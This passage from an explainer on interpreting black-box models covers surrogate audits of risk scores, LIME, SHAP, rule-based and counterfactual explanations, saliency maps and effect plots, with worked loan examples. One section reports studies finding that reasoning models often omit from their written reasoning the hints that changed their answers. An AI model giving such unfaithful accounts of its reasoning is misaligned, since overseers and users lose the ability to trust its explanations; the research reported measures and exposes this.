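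Access to the internals helps most with behaviour that queries are likely to miss. If a forest treats incomes between $30,000 and $30,500 differently from all others, random queries will seldom land in that range, but someone who can read the trees will find both thresholds there.

### Distillation into additive models

Distillation means training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Researchers first used it to make large models faster, but the student can also be a readable model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses additive models as students to audit four risk scores. It assumes the auditor can't query the black box and has only a dataset with its past scores, the true outcomes and some of the features.

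The auditor trains two additive models on the same records: a mimic model that predicts the black box's score, and an outcome model that predicts what actually happened. Each model is a sum of curves, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's, which makes them much easier to compare than two decision trees. If the mimic's curve for late payments lies above the outcome model's, the lender's score may penalise late payments more than the repayment record justifies.

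The method's results matched what was already known about two scores. A published score for weapon possession in New York police stops gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. Tan and colleagues applied this score to 126,457 stops, and the mimic recovered those weights and gave zero to every other feature. The Chicago police had released 16 features and said that their risk score used eight of them. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight.

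The approach worked less well on COMPAS. For numerical scores, Tan and colleagues measured fidelity by the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the mimic's score and the real one. The additive model's error was about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. A random forest did no better, so the additive form was not the obstacle. Adding about 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98, so the amount of data was not the obstacle either. Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack features that COMPAS uses, which fits the fact that many questionnaire answers are missing from the data.

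An error of 2 points can move somebody from low to medium risk, so the mimic's curves for COMPAS are weak evidence. For example, the mimic gives people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while the outcome model predicts the highest risk for the young. In the reconstruction by Rudin, Wang and Coker, COMPAS's violence score is also highest at the youngest ages. COMPAS has separate scores for violence and general recidivism, so this may not contradict the mimic. But only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and the mimic could be wrong about them.

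The mimic also assigns more risk to African Americans than the outcome model does. Race may stand in for features that COMPAS uses but the mimic lacks, so this doesn't show that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race so that an audit can detect a racial difference in scores even when the black box never receives race.

### Exact equivalents and their size

Even a surrogate with 100% measured fidelity may disagree with the black box on untested records. Some researchers therefore convert the black box into another kind of model that provably gives the same answer on every possible input.

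*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) replaces a tree ensemble with a single decision tree that gives the same answers. The thresholds in the ensemble's trees divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the ensemble gives a single answer throughout each box. If all the boxes in a region have the same answer, the region becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm compares the ways to divide the region at a threshold, finding the smallest tree for each part, and keeps the division that gives the smallest tree overall. It stores every result to avoid solving the same region twice.

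Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard. Comparing two single trees is much easier because it only requires inspecting their leaves (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026).

Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives average numbers of leaves:

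| Data | Whole forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

The COMPAS row describes a forest trained on data about people whom COMPAS had scored, not the COMPAS model itself. On three datasets the exact tree can have fewer leaves than the forest, and where it is small enough to read, it can replace the forest. On the breast cancer dataset, even the smallest exact tree has 890 leaves. Pruning removes questions that are not needed for any training record and barely changes average accuracy (80.4% before, 80.3% after), but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match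 the forest on every input, so it is an ordinary surrogate again. These forests were also tiny compared with practical ones, which often contain hundreds of trees.

In a larger version of the loan example, the lender records 21 facts and denies a loan when at least 11 hold. A forest of 21 one-question trees can express this rule by majority vote. In a single tree, every path to a denial must include at least 11 facts that hold, so each of the 352,716 combinations with exactly 11 needs its own leaf. Approvals need just as many, for a total of 705,432 leaves, while the points rule still fits on one line. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* shows more generally that, for some forests of *n* trees, the size of any equivalent single tree grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/√*n*.

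Neural networks can also be rewritten exactly as decision trees. In a common type of network, each unit follows a rule called ReLU, which passes on a positive signal and outputs zero otherwise. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, treats each unit as a yes/no question about whether its weighted sum is positive. The answers to all the questions reduce the network to a linear formula, which goes at the leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof and notes the difficulty of finding and storing all the regions, which are groups of inputs that give the same answers. With 64 units in the first layer, the tree has at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion.

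Many branches are impossible because they require contradictory conditions, such as a number being both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Aytekin removed such branches and reduced the tree for a toy network from 16 leaves to 5. But the network is generally a far shorter description than the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used this in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* to encode a tree with 2ᴹ leaves in a network with *M* neurons.

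Even small trees are hard to read because each question can combine all the features. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster exact conversion but concede that its trees may be too complex to understand. They instead use the trees to calculate each feature's importance, and still expect scaling problems with images.

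Logical circuits can also reproduce a network exactly. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) converted small networks whose inputs and units take only the values 0 and 1. A network that told handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became a circuit with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. Two networks that told ones from twos became circuits with 1,298 and 203 nodes. When they converted single neurons with 256 inputs, the circuits grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and at five digits the computer ran out of memory every time.

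Nobody would read a circuit with 5,900 nodes, but a computer can use it to answer questions that would be infeasible to answer from the network itself. For one image of a zero, Shi and colleagues found three white pixels that guarantee the network classifies the image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels show. They could then make the other pixels look like a one, and the network would still classify the image as a zero.

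### Global surrogates in 2025 and 2026

Trepan builds its tree greedily, one question at a time, so low fidelity may come from a poor search rather than from the limits of small trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a remedy that uses programs that find provably optimal trees or rule lists. Given the black box's predictions in place of true labels, these programs return the surrogate with the best balance of fidelity and size.

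An optimal tree can still mislead if no single simple model suits the whole black box. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate may hide differences in how the black box treats different groups of cases. If a lender's model applies different rules to new and returning customers, for instance, a small tree might describe an average of the two that applies to neither group. The paper recommends comparing the global surrogate with local ones, such as LIME's, which imitate the black box only near particular cases. It also recommends flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

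With large language models, researchers have imitated the model's answers to a narrow question instead of everything it does. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted a standard clinical equation to the answers. A 2009 version of that equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment since rejected in medicine. The fitted multipliers were 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

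This is stronger evidence than the race curve for COMPAS because Han and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and drew race independently of the other features, so race could not be a proxy for a missing feature. The evidence of the surrogates' fidelity is weaker. GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7 and its surrogate's was 111.0, but averages can be similar even when the estimates for individual patients differ widely. The language models' answers also clustered at particular values, while the surrogates' estimates spread out smoothly.

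Some researchers who can't inspect a closed language model use an open one as a surrogate. The open model is no easier to interpret, but they can examine its internals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models and found that they agreed on answers much more than on which parts of the input mattered. The gap narrowed after accounting for the correct answer, and reversed when both models were right. As in the promoter task, some of the agreement came from both models being correct. Other researchers train replacement models to imitate a network's internal signals, but according to *Query Circuits* (2025), these often fail to reconstruct the signals accurately.

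## Explaining a single prediction

A rejected applicant doesn't need to understand the whole model, only why it turned down their application. Explaining that one decision can be easier than imitating the model everywhere, because a complicated model may behave simply among similar applicants. One example is the rejected applicant from earlier, who has high debt, a late payment and a long credit history.

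### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear model to a black box's behaviour around one record. LIME first describes the record in parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text. It then makes copies with some parts missing or changed, and gets the black box's prediction for each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to these predictions, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original. These weights are the explanation.

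In symbols, *b* is the black box, *x* the record, *z* an altered copy and *z*′ a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the record the copy keeps. LIME looks for the linear model *g* that solves:

minimise Σ π(*z*) × (*b*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The sum is the squared disagreement between the two models, weighted by closeness. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies get further away. The penalty Ω is infinite for any model with more than *K* non-zero weights, so the user limits the length of the explanation by choosing *K*.

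With only three facts, eight copies cover every possibility. Suppose each copy either keeps or reverses each of the applicant's answers, and every reversal halves the copy's weight:

| High debt | Late payment | Long history | Denied? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 1 | 1 |
| kept | kept | reversed | 1 | 1/2 |
| kept | reversed | kept | 0 | 1/2 |
| reversed | kept | kept | 0 | 1/2 |
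| kept | reversed | reversed | 1 | 1/4 |
| reversed | kept | reversed | 1 | 1/4 |
| reversed | reversed | kept | 0 | 1/4 |
| reversed | reversed | reversed | 0 | 1/8 |

The best linear fit starts at 0.15, adds 0.56 for the high debt and 0.56 for the late payment, and subtracts 0.44 for the long history. If *K* is two, the explanation leaves out the history. These coefficients depend on how closeness is defined. If each reversal cut a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, the coefficients would be 0.83, 0.83 and −0.17, even though the lender's rule would be the same.

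Most records have too many parts for LIME to try every combination, so it draws its copies at random. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) describe the results as unstable because a second run on the same record uses different copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to transparent models that classified product reviews using at most ten words from each review. LIME was also limited to ten words, and it recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the relevant features of a sparse model, but the experiment did not test whether LIME's weights for those features are right.

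LIME can also expose models that score well for bad reasons. One classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For images, LIME uses superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, as the parts and greys them out in the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one that labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned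 snow. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues presents this classifier as an example of an accidental flaw in training data, but Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the flaw deliberately.

LIME can only explain a prediction using the parts it starts with, such as the superpixels of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No superpixel is responsible for that label, because the tone covers the whole image.

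### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's linear model gives the applicant a score of 0.81, but the lender's decision is 1, so the weights do not add up to the prediction. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a game's winnings among its players, always sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

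SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is 1/2 because the lender denies half of all applicants. It then reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. If the debt is revealed first, the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because the lender denies three in four applicants with high debt. Revealing the late payment next raises it to 1, and revealing the long history last leaves it at 1.

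In a different order, the same facts get different shares. SHAP therefore averages over all the orders:

| Order in which the facts appear | High debt | Late payment | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, payment, history | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Debt, history, payment | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Payment, debt, history | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Payment, history, debt | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| History, debt, payment | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
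| History, payment, debt | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average** | **+1/3** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** |

The averages add up to 1/2, exactly the gap between this applicant's prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 1/2.

The general formula groups together orders that reveal the same facts before feature *i*. With *M* features, and with *v*(*S*) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known, the share of feature *i* is:

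φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For the high debt, the sum is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given definition of a missing feature, only this formula gives additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy requires the shares to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature absent from the record to get a share of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its share does not fall.

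These properties make the division fair in a precise sense, but the numbers are still hard to interpret. The lender would deny this applicant with either a long or a short history, yet the long history gets −1/6, which looks like a point in the applicant's favour. The high debt gets only +1/3, although removing it would lower the prediction from 1 to 0. A Shapley value is an average over situations in which some facts are unknown, so it does not measure the effect of changing one fact while the others stay the same.

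LIME's weights for numerical features can be misread in a similar way. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that these weights are slopes, while SHAP values are contributions. If LIME finds that each extra $1,000 of debt adds 0.02 to the score, an applicant who owes $10,000 more than average gets a contribution of 0.2, and one with average debt gets zero, although the slope is the same for both.

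Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it drops the penalty, treats missing features as SHAP does and uses a specific weight for each combination of features. A combination that keeps *k* of *M* features gets the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)], where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features. The weight is infinite when the combination keeps all the features or none, so the linear model must match the actual prediction in the first case and the average prediction in the second. With three features, the other six combinations each get a weight of 1/3. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

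Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) note in *ExplainerPFN* that exact computation is intractable for general models, including neural networks, so software usually estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts specific to one type of model.

The second difficulty is that features often depend on each other. To find the expected prediction for somebody with high debt, SHAP should average over the payment records that people with high debt actually have. In practice, many programs draw the missing features independently, which can produce applicants unlike almost any real ones. If debt and late payments always occurred together, a model that used only debt and another that used only late payments would make identical predictions for every real applicant, but such a program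 would credit debt in the first model and late payments in the second.

ExplainerPFN estimates Shapley values from data and predictions alone, without querying the black box. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained it on artificial datasets with known Shapley values. It could help an outsider who has past decisions but no access to the model. But they acknowledge that it cannot recover the values of any specific model and instead estimates which attributions are most plausible given the data. It would have to give the same answer for the two identical-looking models.

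### Rules for one decision

A rule can describe a combination of facts that a list of separate weights obscures. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which trains a small decision tree on records that resemble the one being explained.

LORE generates these records with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original record. In each generation, it swaps values between records, changes some values at random and keeps the records with the highest fitness. In one run, fitness is high for records that are close to the original and get the same decision, and in another, for close records that get the opposite decision. After ten generations, LORE has a balanced set from both sides of the black box's decision boundary, and it fits the tree to this set.

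LORE's explanation consists of a rule, taken from the path that the record follows through the tree, and the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes to the record. In one example from Guidotti and colleagues, a lender denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that the lender denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. Two paths to approval each require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different type of job.

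Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a rule that nearly always preserves the prediction, whatever happens to the other features. A rule's precision is the share of altered records satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original, and it must usually be at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage, meaning it applies to the most records.

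For the loan applicant, the rule "high debt" has a precision of 75%. Adding "a late payment" raises the precision to 100%, and the longer rule covers a quarter of all applicants. Anchors builds such rules one condition at a time, keeping several promising candidates at each step. It estimates their precision from random samples and uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

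A rule's main advantage over LIME's weights is that its conditions show where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a sentence is positive. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which could mislead a reader about a sentence that contains "not good". The anchor is "not" together with "bad", so it applies only to sentences that contain both words.

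In one study, 26 students predicted how a program would answer questions about a photograph, and could reply "I don't know". After one LIME explanation, they attempted 72% of the questions for the first photograph and were right on 58% of those. After one anchor, they attempted 32% and were right on 93% of those. They learned less about the program's overall behaviour from the anchor, but became much better at recognising when they could predict it.

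Anchors works poorly near a decision boundary. For one person whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the rule needed nine conditions, including age range, race and occupation, so it was effectively a description of that person. Anchors and LORE also both rely on random samples, so their rules can vary between runs. When Guidotti and colleagues explained a neural network's credit decisions ten times per applicant, the overlap between the features in the rules averaged 0.69 for LORE and 0.53 for Anchors, where 1 would mean the same features every time.

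### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Unlike an anchor with 95% precision, a sufficient reason allows no exceptions. It is a set of facts about the record that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and removing any fact from the set would lose that guarantee. For the loan applicant, "high debt and a late payment" is the only sufficient reason, because it guarantees a denial whether the history is long or short. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" are other names for the same idea.

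Sufficient reasons, unlike an attribution of +1/3, can also be tested by comparing people. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that two decisions by a classifier must be the same if they share a sufficient reason. So if another applicant with the same high debt and late payment gets a loan, the stated reason was false.

One decision can have several sufficient reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a rejected university applicant who failed the essay and the interview, scored below 1450 on the test, and had a middling grade average. The failed essay and interview together are one sufficient reason for the rejection, and the failed interview, low test score and middling grades together are the other.

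The same paper defines necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of facts that share at least one fact with every sufficient reason. The failed interview is a necessary reason by itself. If the applicant had passed it, neither sufficient reason would remain. The failed essay and the low test score together form another necessary reason.

Necessary reasons also help the applicant who has all three of the lender's risk facts. Any two of these facts are a sufficient reason for denial, so the applicant could pay off the debt and still be denied. The necessary reasons are also pairs, which correctly shows that the applicant has to change two facts.

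The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard when the model can take any form, as *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes, and the number of reasons for one decision can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for a decision tree. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by building a much smaller network, designed so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (2026) reports the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its approximate reasoning preserves the guarantee but may keep more features than necessary, and the method includes a way to bound the excess.

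Absolute guarantees can also be too strict. A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, including combinations of values that no applicant has, so it may include a condition that is needed only because of those combinations. Anchors avoids this if its altered records are realistic, but its 95% figure then depends on how it generates them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant often cares less about the reasons for the decision than about how to change it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for a record *x*′ that is as close as possible to the original *x* but gets the desired output *y*′. It minimises:

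λ × (*b*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *b* returns a score, and the first term is large when that score is far from the target *y*′. The second term is the distance between the two records. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to *y*′. For the loan applicant, removing either the high debt or the late payment is enough to reverse the decision, while changing the history has no effect.

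A counterfactual taken from the black box itself is a narrow claim that a single query can confirm. Counterfactuals taken from a surrogate are less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues applied the changes given by LORE's trees, the black box's decision changed in only about 59% of cases on average. The four simpler ways of generating neighbours that they tried did worse, at between 35% and 50%. Anyone who gives an applicant advice based on a surrogate's counterfactual should first run the changed record through the black box.

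Even a correct counterfactual may be useless. On data about people whom COMPAS had scored, LORE explained a black box's high-risk prediction with two counterfactuals: being over 40, or being Native American. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can lower their age or change their race, and suggest that the distance measure could account for such limits.

Rudin objects that even among possible changes, the closest one may not be the easiest for the applicant. An applicant might qualify by paying off $5,000 of debt and increasing savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the lender doesn't know. Applicants may not know which is easier either, and may find out only later that a better-paid job is harder to get than they expected.

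Wachter and colleagues' distance formula divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies. If debts typically vary by $10,000 and annual incomes by $20,000, paying off $5,000 counts as 0.5 and earning $6,000 more counts as 0.3. Because 0.3 is smaller, the method would recommend the higher income to everyone in this position, including a pensioner with $5,000 in the bank, who could probably pay off the debt more easily.

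Researchers who study recourse, people's ability to reverse a decision about them, have offered several replies. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu let the user rule out features that people cannot change and set limits on the others. For linear models, their program then finds the allowed action that minimizes a stated cost function, and can list alternatives. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) search for several different counterfactuals so that the applicant can choose. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) add a causal model, because one action can affect several features. For example, a better-paid job may also increase savings, so the applicant may not have to increase them separately.

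A varied list of options addresses much of Rudin's objection, because applicants can compare how hard each option would be for them, which the lender cannot see. But somebody still has to choose the options, and the easiest one may be missing. A transparent model also lacks information about what each applicant would find hard, but it lets applicants test any plan they think of, including a new one if the first turns out to be too hard.

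### Saliency maps

For images, most explanations of single predictions are saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most affected a network's prediction. The simplest kind measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These measurements are derivatives, and training already computes similar ones for the network's weights, so the maps take little computation. However, they are often speckled and hard to read.

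Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works with larger regions. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each unit responds to some visual pattern and produces a coarse map of where the pattern appears. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly the score for the chosen label would respond to each map, averaged over all positions. It multiplies each map by this average, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

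saliency at position *p* = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(*p*))

Aₖ(*p*) is the value of map *k* at that position, and αₖ is the average response. Suppose there are two maps, with average responses of 2 and −1. A position where the maps have the values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the program highlights it. A position with the values 1 and 4 gets −2, which the program changes to zero. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The maps often have only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 positions, so Grad-CAM can point to a dog's head but not to a few hairs.

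Rudin argues that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". She also criticises showing the map only for the correct label, because readers cannot see that a wrong label would produce much the same map.

Some explanations of image predictions test more than the location of the relevant pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for a photograph of a beagle, kept those superpixels and pasted other pictures over the rest. The network still identified a beagle with more than 90% confidence when the animal appeared to be underwater or to have a human body. This shows that the network can identify the beagle without its legs, but not how it recognises the parts that remain.

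### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model can explain its answer in words, either beforehand as a chain of reasoning or afterwards when asked. Like other outcome explanations, this is meant to explain the output for a single input. But the explanation comes from the black box itself, and there is no local model whose fidelity could be measured. The model learned to produce text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation behind the answer.

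Researchers can still test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures do not describe current models.

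This is stronger evidence than judging whether the reasoning sounds plausible, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. The lending equivalent would be a model that approves an application, denies it after somebody adds "my colleague would reject this", and then cites only the applicant's debt in its explanation. The percentages apply only to planted hints, though, and the models may mention other influences more or less often.

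In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for pairs in which a model repeatedly gave the same answer to both questions and justified each one. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The second figure is compatible with the 25% from the hint test, because a model can answer consistently across questions even when its stated reasoning omits what influenced it.

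Language models can also explain the predictions of other models. Mannocci and colleagues combined a random forest that predicts diabetes with a language model that searches medical texts. In one part of their system, the language model rewrites LIME's explanation of the forest's prediction in plain language. In another, the language model makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains it. The system shows this second explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of test patients. This check makes a contradictory message less likely but, as with a surrogate, matching predictions do not show that the explanation is faithful to the forest.

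## Inspecting how a model behaves

A bank's engineers may only want to know how their model's decisions change with an applicant's debt, not the reason for one decision or a readable copy of the model. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues call this the inspection problem. Its solution is a picture or summary of the model's behaviour which, unlike a surrogate tree or LIME's linear model, can't predict anything for a new applicant. Some inspection methods only query the black box, while others examine the signals inside it.

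### Average and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The investigator takes *n* records, sets the feature to the value *v* in all of them, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the black box's predictions:

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *b*(*v*, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ stands for the other features of record *i*. In the loan example, the investigator sets high debt in all eight equally common combinations of facts. The lender then denies six of the eight, so the partial dependence is 0.75. When the investigator removes high debt from all eight, the lender denies two, so the partial dependence is 0.25.

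The rise from 0.25 to 0.75 suggests that debt matters moderately to everyone. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, skip the averaging and show *b*(*v*, *r*ᵢ) for each record separately:

| Applicant's other facts | Share of applicants | Without high debt | With high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | Approve | Approve |
| Late payment only | 1/4 | Approve | Deny |
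| Short history only | 1/4 | Approve | Deny |
| Both | 1/4 | Deny | Deny |

Debt has no effect on the outcome for half of the applicants and determines it for the other half, so the average shows a moderate effect that applies to none of them.

Both methods can mislead when features are correlated because, like many SHAP programs, they run the model on unrealistic applicants. If high debt and late payments always occurred together, the lender would deny every applicant with high debt and approve everyone else, but the partial dependence would still rise only from 0.25 to 0.75. Each individual curve would have a real applicant at one end and an imaginary one at the other. A complicated model's predictions for the imaginary applicants may be arbitrary because its training data contained nobody like them.

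### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce this problem for numerical features by making only small changes to each record. The investigator divides the feature's range into intervals and, for the records in each interval, calculates how much the prediction changes on average between its lower and upper edge. Adding up these changes gives the curve:

ALE(*v*) = Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ [*b*(*z*ₖ, *r*ᵢ) − *b*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)]

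The outer sum runs over the intervals up to *v*, and the inner sum over the *n*ₖ records in interval *k*, whose edges are *z*ₖ₋₁ and *z*ₖ. Most programs then shift the curve so that its average is zero.

Suppose another lender calculates a risk score by multiplying an applicant's debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, by their number of late payments. The applicants form four equal groups, who owe $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 and have one, two, three and four late payments respectively.

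| Debt | Partial dependence | ALE | Score with one late payment | Score with four late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| $20,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| $30,000 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| $40,000 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Calculating the partial dependence requires querying imaginary applicants who owe $40,000 but have only one late payment. ALE changes each person's debt by only $10,000, so its queries stay closer to real applicants. But the ALE curve bends upward even though every applicant's own score rises in a straight line. It bends because each step averages over different people, and those with larger debts also have more late payments. The curve therefore can't predict how one person's score would change if their debt rose from $10,000 to $40,000.

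### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output varies when its inputs vary. Guidotti and colleagues describe a method by Cortez that summarises the effect of a feature by the range, gradient or variance of the predictions. The range is the highest prediction minus the lowest as the feature varies. If the investigator keeps the other features fixed, the result depends on their values. The range for high debt, for example, is 0 for an applicant with no other risk facts but 1 for an applicant with a late payment.

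Another version considers all applicants at once and calculates the share of the variance in decisions that one feature accounts for:

*S*ⱼ = Var(E[*b* | *x*ⱼ]) / Var(*b*)

E[*b* | *x*ⱼ] is the average decision among applicants with a given value of feature *j*. In the loan example, this average is 1/4 for applicants without high debt and 3/4 for those with it, so its variance is 1/16. The variance of the decisions is 1/4, so *S* for debt is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4. The *S* values for the three facts add up to 3/4, and the remaining quarter of the variance comes from how the facts combine.

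This calculation uses only real applicants, but correlation causes a different problem. If high debt and late payments always occur together, either one predicts every decision perfectly. Both then get an *S* of 1, so the shares add up to 2 and we can't tell from them which fact the model uses.

### From active neurons to circuits

Researchers can look inside a model to find out what information it uses. Guidotti and colleagues use the category "neurons activation" for methods that examine which units of a neural network respond to particular inputs. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays the activity in every layer while a network processes images or video. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single unit that distinguished positive from negative text about as well as strong existing methods.

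This work has since grown into mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most units are harder to interpret than Radford's because they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to one concept. They call these patterns features, a word also used for a model's inputs, so "internal features" is clearer. A circuit is a set of internal features or other components that together produce some behaviour.

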